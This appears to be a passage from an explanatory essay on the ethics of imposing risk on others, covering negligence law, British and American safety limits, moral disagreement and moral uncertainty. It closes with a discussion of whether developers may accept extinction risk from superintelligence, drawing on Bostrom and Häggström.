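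There may be practical reasons to protect the owner, since few people would build a plant that the town could close on a whim. These reasons would justify giving the owner notice, and perhaps a few years to fit the filter, but they wouldn't make the deaths in those years acceptable.

### Custom and compliance in court

Judges give custom and permits less weight than the owner does. The leading American case on custom began in March 1928, when a gale off New Jersey caught two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Two barges sank, though their crews survived. The trial judge held the tugs partly responsible because they had no working radios, which could have brought them weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs' owner appealed. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) found the barges unfit for the voyage too, because their pumps had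 failed in weather that they should have withstood.

The tugs' owner could say that hardly anyone in the trade did better. In the Second Circuit's *T. J. Hooper* opinion, which the economist Jim Whitney extracts for teaching, Hand noted that only one line supplied its tugs with radios. The others relied on crew members' own sets, which were "partly a toy". But an adequate set cost little. Hand accepted that careful people usually do what is common, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available equipment. He thought some precautions were so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Judges were still quoting the opinion in 2000, in a case where an expert conceded that a trucker couldn't ignore temperature instructions just because they weren't on the bill of lading.

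So the plant's owner can't dismiss the residents' demand for a filter just because no similar plant has one. But radios were cheap and the filter costs $15 million a year, so Hand's reasoning doesn't show that this plant needs one.

American courts treat compliance with safety statutes in much the same way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, counts compliance as evidence of care but not as proof. Legislators write rules for ordinary cases and can't foresee the conditions at every site, so a careful person sometimes has to do more than a statute requires. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court let a jury consider whether a railroad should have posted a flagman at a dangerous crossing in Detroit, although no official had ordered one.

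An owner who cites a permit may therefore not even have shown that running the plant unfiltered is legal, because a jury could still find it negligent. There are exceptions, such as *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocked patients' claims under state law that the devices should have been safer. If Congress gave the plant's permit the same effect, the residents would lose their legal remedy, but that would not settle whether the fumes wrong them.

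Courts also sometimes let a business carry on after finding that it wrongs its neighbours. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant's dust and vibration were a nuisance. But the plant had cost more than $45 million, and the court let it keep operating if the company paid the neighbours $185,000 in permanent damages. A dissenting judge objected that this amounted to licensing a continuing wrong. The neighbours were at least suing over damage to their property, which money can make good.

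### Learned Hand's formula

If neither custom nor a permit settles how much care people owe, judges need some other test. Hand proposed one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sunk with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that people owe a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L):

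B < P × L

Crews were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour. Hand thought an accident was likely enough that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

If L is $14 million, the value of a statistical life, the formula gives the same answer for the plant as cost-benefit analysis. The filter costs $15 million a year and prevents an expected loss of $14 million, so the formula doesn't require it. The calculation for the whole town has to use the expected number of deaths, which is one, rather than the 63% chance of at least one death. Using 63% would put the loss below $9 million, because it would count a year with three deaths as no worse than a year with one.

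Hand's formula applies to every precaution the owner leaves out, so an owner who has priced only the $15 million filter hasn't yet passed his test. Suppose a simpler filter would remove 80% of the risk for $6 million a year. It would prevent $11.2 million of expected loss, so the owner would be negligent not to fit it. The better filter would then cost $9 million more and prevent only another $2.8 million of loss, so the owner could decline the upgrade without being negligent.

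Hand didn't expect much precision. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that the burden was the only one of the three quantities that could ever be estimated numerically, and that often even that was impossible. He would probably have been surprised to see the judgment about a death depend on a difference of 7%.

In *Balancing Acts* (2006), the law professor Lyons rejects the economic reading of negligence law and argues that the law works like the doctrine of double effect. When someone foresees harm without intending it, judges ask whether the good that person was pursuing was important enough to justify the risk. They consider both sides' rights as well as the size of the gain and the loss. On this reading, a jury could calculate the gain and the loss correctly and still think $15 million a poor reason for letting someone die.

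### Official limits

Regulators can't wait for juries, so they set limits in advance. Britain's best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, whose *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. HSE generally considers an activity unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. It considers a chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those figures, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

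The plant's risk of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the upper limit and ten times the lower one. A British owner has to do more than stay under the upper limit. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, HSE expected operators to say what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they hadn't done it. Cost was a good reason only if it was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

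HSE suggested that operators in the middle band should have to spend up to a multiple of what a precaution was worth, rising from 1 at the bottom of the band to perhaps 10 at the top. It didn't settle how the multiple should rise. For the plant, it is about 1.8 if it rises in a straight line with the risk, and 5.5 if it rises by the same amount each time the risk gets ten times bigger. At $14 million a life, the owner would have to spend up to about $25 million a year in the first case or $77 million in the second. Either way, the owner has to fit the $15 million filter, which Hand's formula doesn't require.

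The filter is harder to justify with the British value of life than with the American one. HSE's guidance used about £1.65 million for each death prevented, in 2008 prices, or around $3.5 million after inflation. At that value, the filter would cost more than four times its benefit, and whether the owner had to fit it would depend on the factor. A British owner would probably have to, because HSE uses higher values for risks that people are especially averse to, and its guidance let inspectors raise the factor where many children live nearby. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of the cost-benefit calculation, so if similar plants have filters, this one needs a filter too.

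HSE's advice on new housing shows how much official limits depend on cost. HSE would generally advise against building homes beside a chemical plant if the risk of death there were above 10 in a million a year, the same risk that people living near the plant already face. It is stricter about new homes because refusing permission to build is cheap compared with making an existing site safer. The figure for existing plants therefore doesn't measure how much risk people have a right to be free from.

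The gross disproportion test may itself be dropped. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from Britain's highest court that called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed a plain test of proportionality instead. The UK government replied in March 2026 that it would define gross disproportion in law for nuclear employers, but it did not change HSE's numerical boundaries for other industries. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. If Parliament extended a plain proportionality test to chemical plants, a cost 7% above the benefit might be enough to excuse the owner, even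 though the fumes would be just as dangerous.

American regulators also use the figure 1 in 10,000, but their limit is much stricter because it covers a lifetime, while the British limit covers a single year. In 1989, EPA decided that for hazardous air pollutants it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, before considering cost. The plant's lifetime risk is about 7 in 10,000, so if the fumes cause cancer, its risk is a tenth of the British limit but about seven times EPA's.

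#### Benzene before and after 1980

The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene case shows that a legal limit can lag far behind the danger. In 1978 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new limit because OSHA hadn't first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. According to the lead opinion, a workplace can be "safe" without being free of risk.

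OSHA gathered the evidence and reinstated the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It estimated that among 1,000 workers exposed for their whole working lives, benzene would cause about 95 deaths from leukaemia at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. In 1986, an employer could still legally expose workers to 9 parts per million. The American limit is still 1 part per million, while the European Union's fell to 0.2 in April 2026. Benzene is equally poisonous in both places, so either at least one of these limits is wrong or more than one limit is morally acceptable.

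### When a legal limit can settle the matter

Aquinas thought that morality often leaves several answers open. In his account, lawmakers can derive some rules from natural law as conclusions, as they derive "do not kill" from "do not harm". In other cases they have to settle a detail themselves, which he called *determinatio*. Natural law requires some punishment for wrongdoers but doesn't fix the penalty, just as a builder who knows what a house is still has to choose its shape. Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), compares the lawmaker to an architect designing a maternity hospital. The doors have to be big enough for people to get through, but the brief doesn't fix their exact height. Once the architect has chosen, the builders should follow the drawings, even though other drawings would have been just as good.

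An owner can defend the permit well by arguing that the town needs an exact limit, which none of the moral theories supplies. Owners who set their own limits would tend to favour themselves, and nobody could tell when one of them had gone too far. An owner who voluntarily fitted an expensive filter might also lose business to a competitor who didn't, whereas a legal limit applies to both.

Suppose that, with filters at this price, any limit between 1 in a million and 1 in 5 million a year would be fair, and the council picks 1 in 2 million. Residents who wanted 1 in 5 million then have no complaint against an owner who complies, and an owner who wanted 1 in a million still has to comply. If the council had picked 1 in 1,000, it would have been wrong, because that limit is outside the fair range.

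Raz explains why the owner should normally use the council's number instead of working out a better one. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. The owner already has a reason not to endanger the neighbours, but also has $15 million a year at stake and perhaps no toxicologist. A good regulator employs several toxicologists and gains nothing from the result. Raz adds that a legitimate decision replaces the reasons behind it, as an arbitrator's ruling replaces the arguments the two sides made, so an owner who complies doesn't have to keep reopening the question.

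This supports the owner's case less than it seems to, because a limit only forbids going above it. The owner can treat it as permission to go right up to the limit only if the regulator considered precautions like the filter and decided not to require them. Britain's upper limit isn't that kind of permission, since HSE expects operators to go well below it when they reasonably can.

Authority also depends on who knows more. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, the plant's owner may understand the fumes better than any inspector, and can't rely on the regulator's limit if the plant's own monitors show that the fumes are twice as deadly as the regulator believes. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. Someone checking a long sum may have to redo it to find an error of several thousand,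 but if exactly one of the figures includes a fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong. The owner needn't repeat the regulator's toxicology, but ought to point out an obvious mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point.

#### Fair procedure and honest information

Even a limit within the open range binds the residents only if the council chose it fairly and knew what it was choosing. A reasonable example is HSE's limit for disasters, which treats it as intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE derived this limit from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The people who chose the limit had seen the evidence and answered to voters, although nobody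 could have deduced the exact figure from a moral principle.

Regulators didn't have the evidence in the case of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. In the early 1970s, American employers could legally expose workers to 500 parts per million. In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner describe how chemical companies learned that the gas caused cancer in rats at half that level and kept the finding from federal officials. After workers died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million. A company that had helped to hide the finding couldn't defend itself by saying that it had stayed within the legal limit.

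#### Capture and outdated rules

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to recognise, because industries are also entitled to argue their case and are sometimes right. In the case of Britain's nuclear reforms, for example, the government says that the regulator's target for public radiation doses, 0.02 millisieverts a year, is far too cautious when the average person gets 2.6 from all sources, and that it leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone reply that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. They suspect that pressure to sustain the country's submarine industry partly explains this.

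Nail, whose law firm made a submission to the taskforce, says the taskforce's new test is "substantively identical" to the one the firm proposed. That is a reason to ask who spoke for the people living near the reactors, though it doesn't prove capture, since the proposal follows a criticism that a senior judge had already made. The UK government promised to consult industry and trade unions on the new definition and to maintain the public's protection, but its consultation plan doesn't mention those neighbours. In the plant's case, the signs of capture would be much clearer if the owner paid for the councillors' campaigns and supplied the only risk estimate they saw. The limit would then just be the owner's preference made official.

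A limit can also start out fair and become outdated. Suppose the council settled on 1 in 100,000 twenty years ago, when the only available filter cost $200 million a year and would have closed the plant, the town's biggest employer. The council has never considered a filter that costs $15 million, and an owner who gets quotes from suppliers will probably know about one long before the council does.

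Some outdated rules are too strict, as the British government thinks the radiation target is. An owner stuck with one should obey it while arguing for a change, even though the delay costs money. When the limit is too lax, about one resident dies for each year of delay, so an owner who knows about the cheaper filter shouldn't wait for the council to ask for it.

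## Deciding when moral frameworks disagree

A council that revises an outdated limit has to choose a new one, and moral philosophers will give it conflicting advice. Suppose a councillor has heard all the owner's and residents' arguments and has to vote on whether to require the $15 million filter. The main frameworks lead to the following judgments about the unfiltered plant.

| Framework | May the owner leave out the filter? | What the answer depends on |
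|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes at $14 million a life, no at $16 million | What people would pay for safety, and the principle that the owner's gain can outweigh the residents' loss |
| McCarthy's theory of rights | Probably not | The principle that a benefit must far exceed the burden on the people whose rights it infringes |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | Probably yes for a sole owner, no for a million equal shareholders | The principle that each person's complaint counts separately, discounted by its probability |
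| *Ex post* contractualism | No | The principle that the complaint of whoever dies counts in full |
| Natural law, as Finnis and Grisez understand it | Probably not | Whether the owner would accept the same risk from others, and what limits the community has set |

Little of this disagreement is about facts, since all five verdicts assume the same number of deaths and the same price for the filter. Better evidence could still bring most of the frameworks into agreement. If the fumes turned out to kill ten people a year, the filter would easily pass a cost-benefit test, and if they killed one person a century, most of the frameworks would let the owner leave it out. Between those figures, the frameworks differ mainly over whether one person's savings can justify another person's death, but also over who sets the numbers. An economist infers the value of safety from what individual workers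 and consumers choose, while Finnis leaves the limit to the community.

The councillor can start with what the frameworks agree on. If the simpler $6 million filter were available, every framework in the table except *ex ante* contractualism with a sole owner would require at least that. But suppose no such filter is available.

### Mackie's argument against moral facts

The owner may welcome the table, because if experts can't agree, perhaps there is no fact about whether the plant wrongs anyone. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1977. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains, he started from the fact that moral codes differ across societies and periods, and between groups in the same society. He admitted that this alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because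 they lack evidence, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He found this explanation more plausible than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly.

Mackie's explanation could be correct even if there are moral facts. A town may approve of a chemical plant because it has lived off the plant for fifty years, and its approval may still be right or wrong. Mackie's argument against moral facts therefore needs another premise, such as David Wiggins's suggestion that people would come to agree on a true moral claim under favourable circumstances. With that premise, lasting disagreement counts against moral facts only if the circumstances have been favourable.

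In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) gives several reasons to think they haven't. Some apparently moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people who both want to save the most lives disagree about which switch to press. He doubts that this explains all moral disagreement, because nobody expects a Nazi to start supporting human rights after learning about the physiology of pain.

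Enoch thinks self-interest explains much more. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it isn't surprising that nearly everyone disagrees, because agreeing would mean giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people. Mathematicians rarely have that much at stake in whether a conjecture is true, so we should expect them to agree more. Enoch adds that it would have been much stranger if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had defended it.

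This explains the dispute in the town well, since both sides have so much at stake. It explains the disagreement in the table less well, because few philosophers of risk have such a personal stake in the answer. Derek Parfit suggested another reason moral theorists haven't converged, which is that people have reasoned about morality without religious constraints for only a short time. That is a good reason to keep looking for agreement, but only weak evidence that theorists will reach it.

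Experts also disagree about economics, where few people doubt that there are facts. And they disagree about whether Mackie was right that there are no moral facts. If expert disagreement showed that a question had no correct answer, that question wouldn't have one either.

The owner would gain little from Mackie's conclusion. If there are no moral facts, the owner has no moral duty to fit a filter, but the residents also have no moral duty to leave the chimney alone, and the council wrongs nobody by closing the plant.

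### How divided philosophers are

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, the view that duties and rights limit what people may do to get good results. Consequentialism, the view that only results matter, had 31% support, and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, had 37%. Some philosophers chose more than one view, and 18% gave another answer. On Mackie's question, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26% towards anti-realism.

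They agreed more about some cases than about theories. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, while 13% wouldn't. When the choice was whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five, 56% were against it and 22% in favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, also cites research suggesting that ethicists have clear majority views in several practical debates often considered deadlocked.

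Nobody asked these philosophers about the plant, so the councillor shouldn't count the 31% as votes for leaving out the filter. A consequentialist may value a life at more than $14 million, or think that a dollar does more good for a poor resident than for a rich owner. The survey also mainly covered people who publish in English, and Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that philosophers' opinions tend towards the truth.

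### Whether to give way to people who disagree

Suppose the councillor finds one framework convincing, but a colleague who has read the same arguments just as carefully rejects it. Philosophers call the colleague an epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as the councillor to judge the matter correctly.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge the winners of a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you are 70% confident of being right whenever you disagree, you will end up very confident that your friend made most of the mistakes, even though you never learned who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident each time.

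Sarah McGrath draws a similar conclusion about moral knowledge. On her view, you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to hotly contested subjects such as capital punishment, though she doesn't count a lone outlier as a peer. If the dispute over the plant is that evenly balanced, neither the councillor nor the owner can claim to know whether the fumes wrong the residents.

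Elga thinks this doesn't require giving up nearly every controversial opinion, because people have fewer peers than they suppose. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on it as she is. This makes the view easier to follow, perhaps too easy, since a councillor could dismiss everyone with a different outlook and consult only people who already agree with her.

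In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects equal weight. He describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident of something and the other 69%. Each accepts that the other's level of confidence is also reasonable, so it's hard to see why either should change their own. A defender of equal weight can answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but that is very hard to believe when the difference is so small. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts, along with everyone's opinions about it. If the arguments really favour the filter, a councillor who judged them well needn't drop to 50% because her colleague judged them badly. But the colleague may be equally sure of having judged them well.

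Some moral disagreements may come down to intuition, with two people finding opposite things obvious though neither is mistaken about the facts. Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, argues that your own intuitions can guide your reasoning directly, so you can rationally trust them in a way that you don't trust other people's. Disagreement might then lower your confidence without making you give up the belief. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues instead that both people should suspend judgment, because everyone relies on their own moral intuitions without first checking how reliable they are, and an intuition isn't more trustworthy just because it's yours.

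That seems right for a pure clash of intuitions, but the owner's disagreement with the residents isn't one. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* considers when people can reasonably think they are better placed to judge than their opponents, as William Wilberforce could when he opposed slavery. Their case is stronger if their opponents would admit that such an advantage exists and something plausibly explains why those opponents haven't noticed their own disadvantage. Most owners would admit that a large financial stake distorts other people's judgment, and the same stake could explain why they don't notice it distorting theirs. But the residents have a stake too, so this is a better argument for consulting people outside the town than for believing the residents.

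The councillor still has to vote. Even if she suspends judgment about the plant, it will keep running unfiltered until the council acts.

### Voting without knowing which theory is true

Suppose she is 60% confident in a cost-benefit view, on which leaving out the filter is 1 unit better than fitting it, and 40% confident in a rights view, on which leaving it out is 10 units worse. One method, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. She would then vote against the filter.

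MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that she should also consider how much is at stake on each theory, when it's possible to compare the stakes. She multiplies each theory's score for leaving out the filter by her confidence in the theory, and adds the results:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

The total is negative, so she should vote to require the filter, even though she thinks leaving it out is more likely than not to be better. If the rights view made leaving it out worse by only 1 unit, the total would be 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, and she should vote against the filter. The total changes sign at 1.5 units. With the original 10 units, she would have to be about 91% confident in the cost-benefit view before voting against the filter.

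People already reason this way about facts. A driver slows down for a shape in the road that is probably a bag but might be a child. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* applies the method to Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. The fish curry scores −90 on a theory that counts the suffering of fish and 10, for Devon's enjoyment, on a theory that doesn't. The tofu curry scores 5 on both. Devon should therefore order the tofu unless he is more than 95% confident that the suffering of fish doesn't matter.

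Following the most likely theory gives odd results. Suppose the councillor notices that her 60% confidence in the cost-benefit view covers two versions of it, one that values lives using wages and another that uses surveys, and she gives each 30%. The rights view is now the single view she finds most likely, so she votes for the filter, although she is no more confident in that view than before.

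Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that the method can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory a person takes seriously. For example, suppose the councillor leaves out the filter this year, which gains 1 unit on the cost-benefit view and loses 10 on the rights view. Next year a new argument makes the rights view her favourite, and she follows it in a different case, gaining 1 unit on that view and losing 10 on the cost-benefit view. She has lost 9 units on each view, and would have lost nothing on either if she had decided both cases the other way.

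#### Comparing units

The calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing on both theories. On the cost-benefit view, the filter wastes $1 million a year, which the councillor could call 1 unit. But a rights theorist who objects to pricing deaths in dollars won't tell her how many millions a wrongful death is worth. She chose the figure of 10 herself, and if she had chosen 1.4, she would have voted against the filter.

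She could try giving every theory the same spread of scores. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a method like this, variance voting, for theories whose units can't be compared. But if she does this for just two options, filter and no filter, both theories have the same amount at stake. She then always follows the likelier theory, which is the result she was trying to avoid. Gustafsson also argues that the problem with My Favourite Theory extends to methods that avoid comparing units, including this kind of scaling.

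Comparing units risks what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the councillor gives a 0.1% chance to a view on which causing an innocent death is a million units worse than any expense. That view contributes −1,000 to the total, which outweighs everything else. It would also rule out driving. The owner could use the same reasoning by proposing a view on which forcing people to spend their own money is a million units worse than letting neighbours die.

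The calculation is more useful if she tries a range of numbers. The filter is the better choice at any figure above 1.5, whether that is 10 or 10,000. She therefore only has to judge whether wronging 100,000 people and killing about one of them a year, if the rights view is true, is more than 1.5 times as bad as wasting $1 million, if the cost-benefit view is true, and most people would say it is.

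#### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed a different model, which he had worked on with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The councillor's parliament would have 60 delegates for the cost-benefit view and 40 for the rights view. Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 could win every vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a rule that gives a motion with 40% of the votes a 40% chance of passing, so the minority has something to bargain with.

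Suppose the council also has to decide on a strict noise rule for factories. The 60 cost-benefit delegates think the filter would waste a little money and the noise rule an enormous amount. The 40 rights delegates care a great deal about the filter and only slightly about noise. If the cost-benefit delegates agree to the filter and the rights delegates drop the noise rule, both groups can expect to do better than if they left the two votes to chance. They don't need a common unit for the two theories, because each delegate compares the filter with the noise rule under only one theory.

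Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". The result depends heavily on what else is on the agenda. Without a noise rule to trade, the filter would have a 40% chance of passing, and if it failed, the councillor could hardly justify that to the residents by citing a random draw in an imaginary parliament. It's also strange for the residents' safety to depend on whether the town is debating noise.

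### Justifying the vote to everyone

The parliament might settle the councillor's own doubts, but her vote also binds people who reject her theories. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about morality and religion because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. Enoch notes that Rawls explicitly denied that such disagreement supports scepticism about morality. Rawls looked for reasons that citizens could still offer one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach is called public reason, and under it a government can legitimately use force only if it can justify that force on principles all its citizens could reasonably accept.

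The councillor therefore can't defend the filter with Locke's argument that the residents are God's property, or oppose it just because she is a consequentialist. She can cite the emissions data, the cost, and the fact that the residents bear the risk while the owner keeps the money. People with very different moral theories can agree that these things matter, though the owner could agree and still think the cost matters more.

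The owner might use public reason to argue that the town can't justify the filter to everyone and so can't impose it. But if the council does nothing, the police will still remove residents who try to block the chimney. That is also a use of force, and the council would have to justify it to the residents.

When shared reasons don't settle the question, the town needs a procedure for deciding, and people disagree about procedures too. Suppose the wind blows most of the fumes over the east side. The west side wants a town-wide ballot, the east side wants a veto, and the owner wants a panel of engineers. They could vote on which procedure to use, but first they would have to decide who gets to vote, and that needs another procedure. Rawls's principle has a similar difficulty, because some apparently reasonable people reject it. So does the advice to give way to one's peers, since philosophers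 as capable as Elga and Kelly disagree about it.

Waldron and Christiano don't require everyone to agree to a procedure before it can bind people, a requirement that would make this regress fatal. They defend majority voting on the ground that it treats people as equals, whether or not the losers accept that argument. Their claim is a moral claim like any other, and somebody has to defend it without first getting everyone's permission.

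The councillor doesn't need to rank the procedures if the ballot, the east side and an outside panel would all require the filter. If they would disagree, she has some reason to prefer the procedure whose mistakes are easiest to correct. The town can reverse an unnecessary filter requirement next year, but it can't reverse a death caused by the lack of a filter.

The councillor might also feel that such deep disagreement obliges her to compromise with the owner. In *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, May (2005) imagines a politician, Jane, who already holds the best position on an issue. Her society's disagreement gives her no moral reason to change it. Jane might still accept a weaker law if she lacks the votes for a better one, but her reason would be that others have the power to block the better one. The councillor can't assume that her own position is the best, so the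 owner's arguments may give her a reason to change it, but the disagreement alone does not.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If expert disagreement means that nobody can be sure running the unfiltered plant is wrong, it also means that nobody can be sure it's permissible. So the disagreement doesn't establish the right to run it that the owner claims. Owners sometimes argue that nobody can tell them to stop while experts disagree, but doubt is a better reason not to send them to prison, because courts shouldn't punish people for something that may not be wrong. That reason doesn't apply to a rule requiring a filter from next year, because the rule isn't a punishment.

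The residents would go too far if they answered that nobody should ever risk other people's lives while the morality of doing so is in doubt. That rule would let anyone with a half-plausible moral objection to driving stop all traffic. It also fails when caution could kill people. If fitting the filter would shut the plant and leave the region without clean drinking water, either choice could kill people, and moral doubt alone wouldn't favour either one.

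In the plant's case, if the councillor is wrong to require the filter, the town wastes some of the owner's money. If she is wrong not to require it, the fumes go on wronging the residents and killing some of them. The second mistake is much worse, so the residents get the benefit of the doubt. But if the filter cost $15 billion and prevented one death a century, the same reasoning would favour the owner.

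## A full case: who may accept the risk of advanced AI for everyone

Requiring an unnecessary filter wastes only money, so the plant is a fairly easy case. Advanced AI is harder because people who want to build it quickly say that delay also leads to deaths.

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. It could kill everyone if its makers failed to give it goals compatible with human survival and then lost control of it. Defenders say the expected gains are large enough to justify going ahead. But developers have a right to do so only if they have a liberty, towards each of the world's eight billion people, to raise that person's chance of death. Their case is stronger than the plant owner's in one respect, because the people at risk might gain as well.

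### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that shared our aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building it would also leave people to die.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

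(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Here 40 is the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and 1,400 is the number they would have after a successful launch. The launch therefore increases people's expected remaining years of life as long as p is below about 97%.

The arithmetic is right, and small changes to the inputs hardly affect the result. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73. That slightly understates the years people have left, since anyone who has reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 45 would lower the limit only to 96.8%. He gets 1,400 by assuming that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

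Whether superintelligence would stop ageing at all matters much more. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, and people of different ages would want different things. At a 30% risk, someone with 10 years left would gain from the launch, because a 70% chance of living 30 more years gives an expected 21 years. A child with 70 years left would lose, because a 70% chance of living 90 more years gives an expected 63.

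The model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He uses a typical measure of this caution from health economics, which would lower the simple model's limit to about 93%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, an option that Bostrom's later models include. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. By the formula in his appendix, the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk is about 19%. After that, the harm from a year's ordinary deaths would outweigh the reduction in risk from another year of safety work.

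Other defenders of speed count deaths instead of years. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a ten-year pause would mean about 620 million more deaths. The pause would save more people than that only if it lowered the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points. So someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 2% to 1% should oppose it, but someone who expects a cut from 25% to 10% should support it.

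This argument is serious enough that anyone who wants a pause should have an answer to it. But it assumes that cures would reach everybody as soon as the AI was running and, like Bostrom's paper, it counts only people alive today. Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply" any policy, partly because a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers could study the real system.

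### Jumping the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You'd refuse. Häggström compares this to the decision then facing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about whether to release GPT-5. A useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the people at risk, unlike the taxi passengers, have not been asked.

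Even tiny risks look bad when they apply to everyone. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't consider this calculation decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses. But that disagreement does little to support developers' case, since he puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages.

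The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continuing AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

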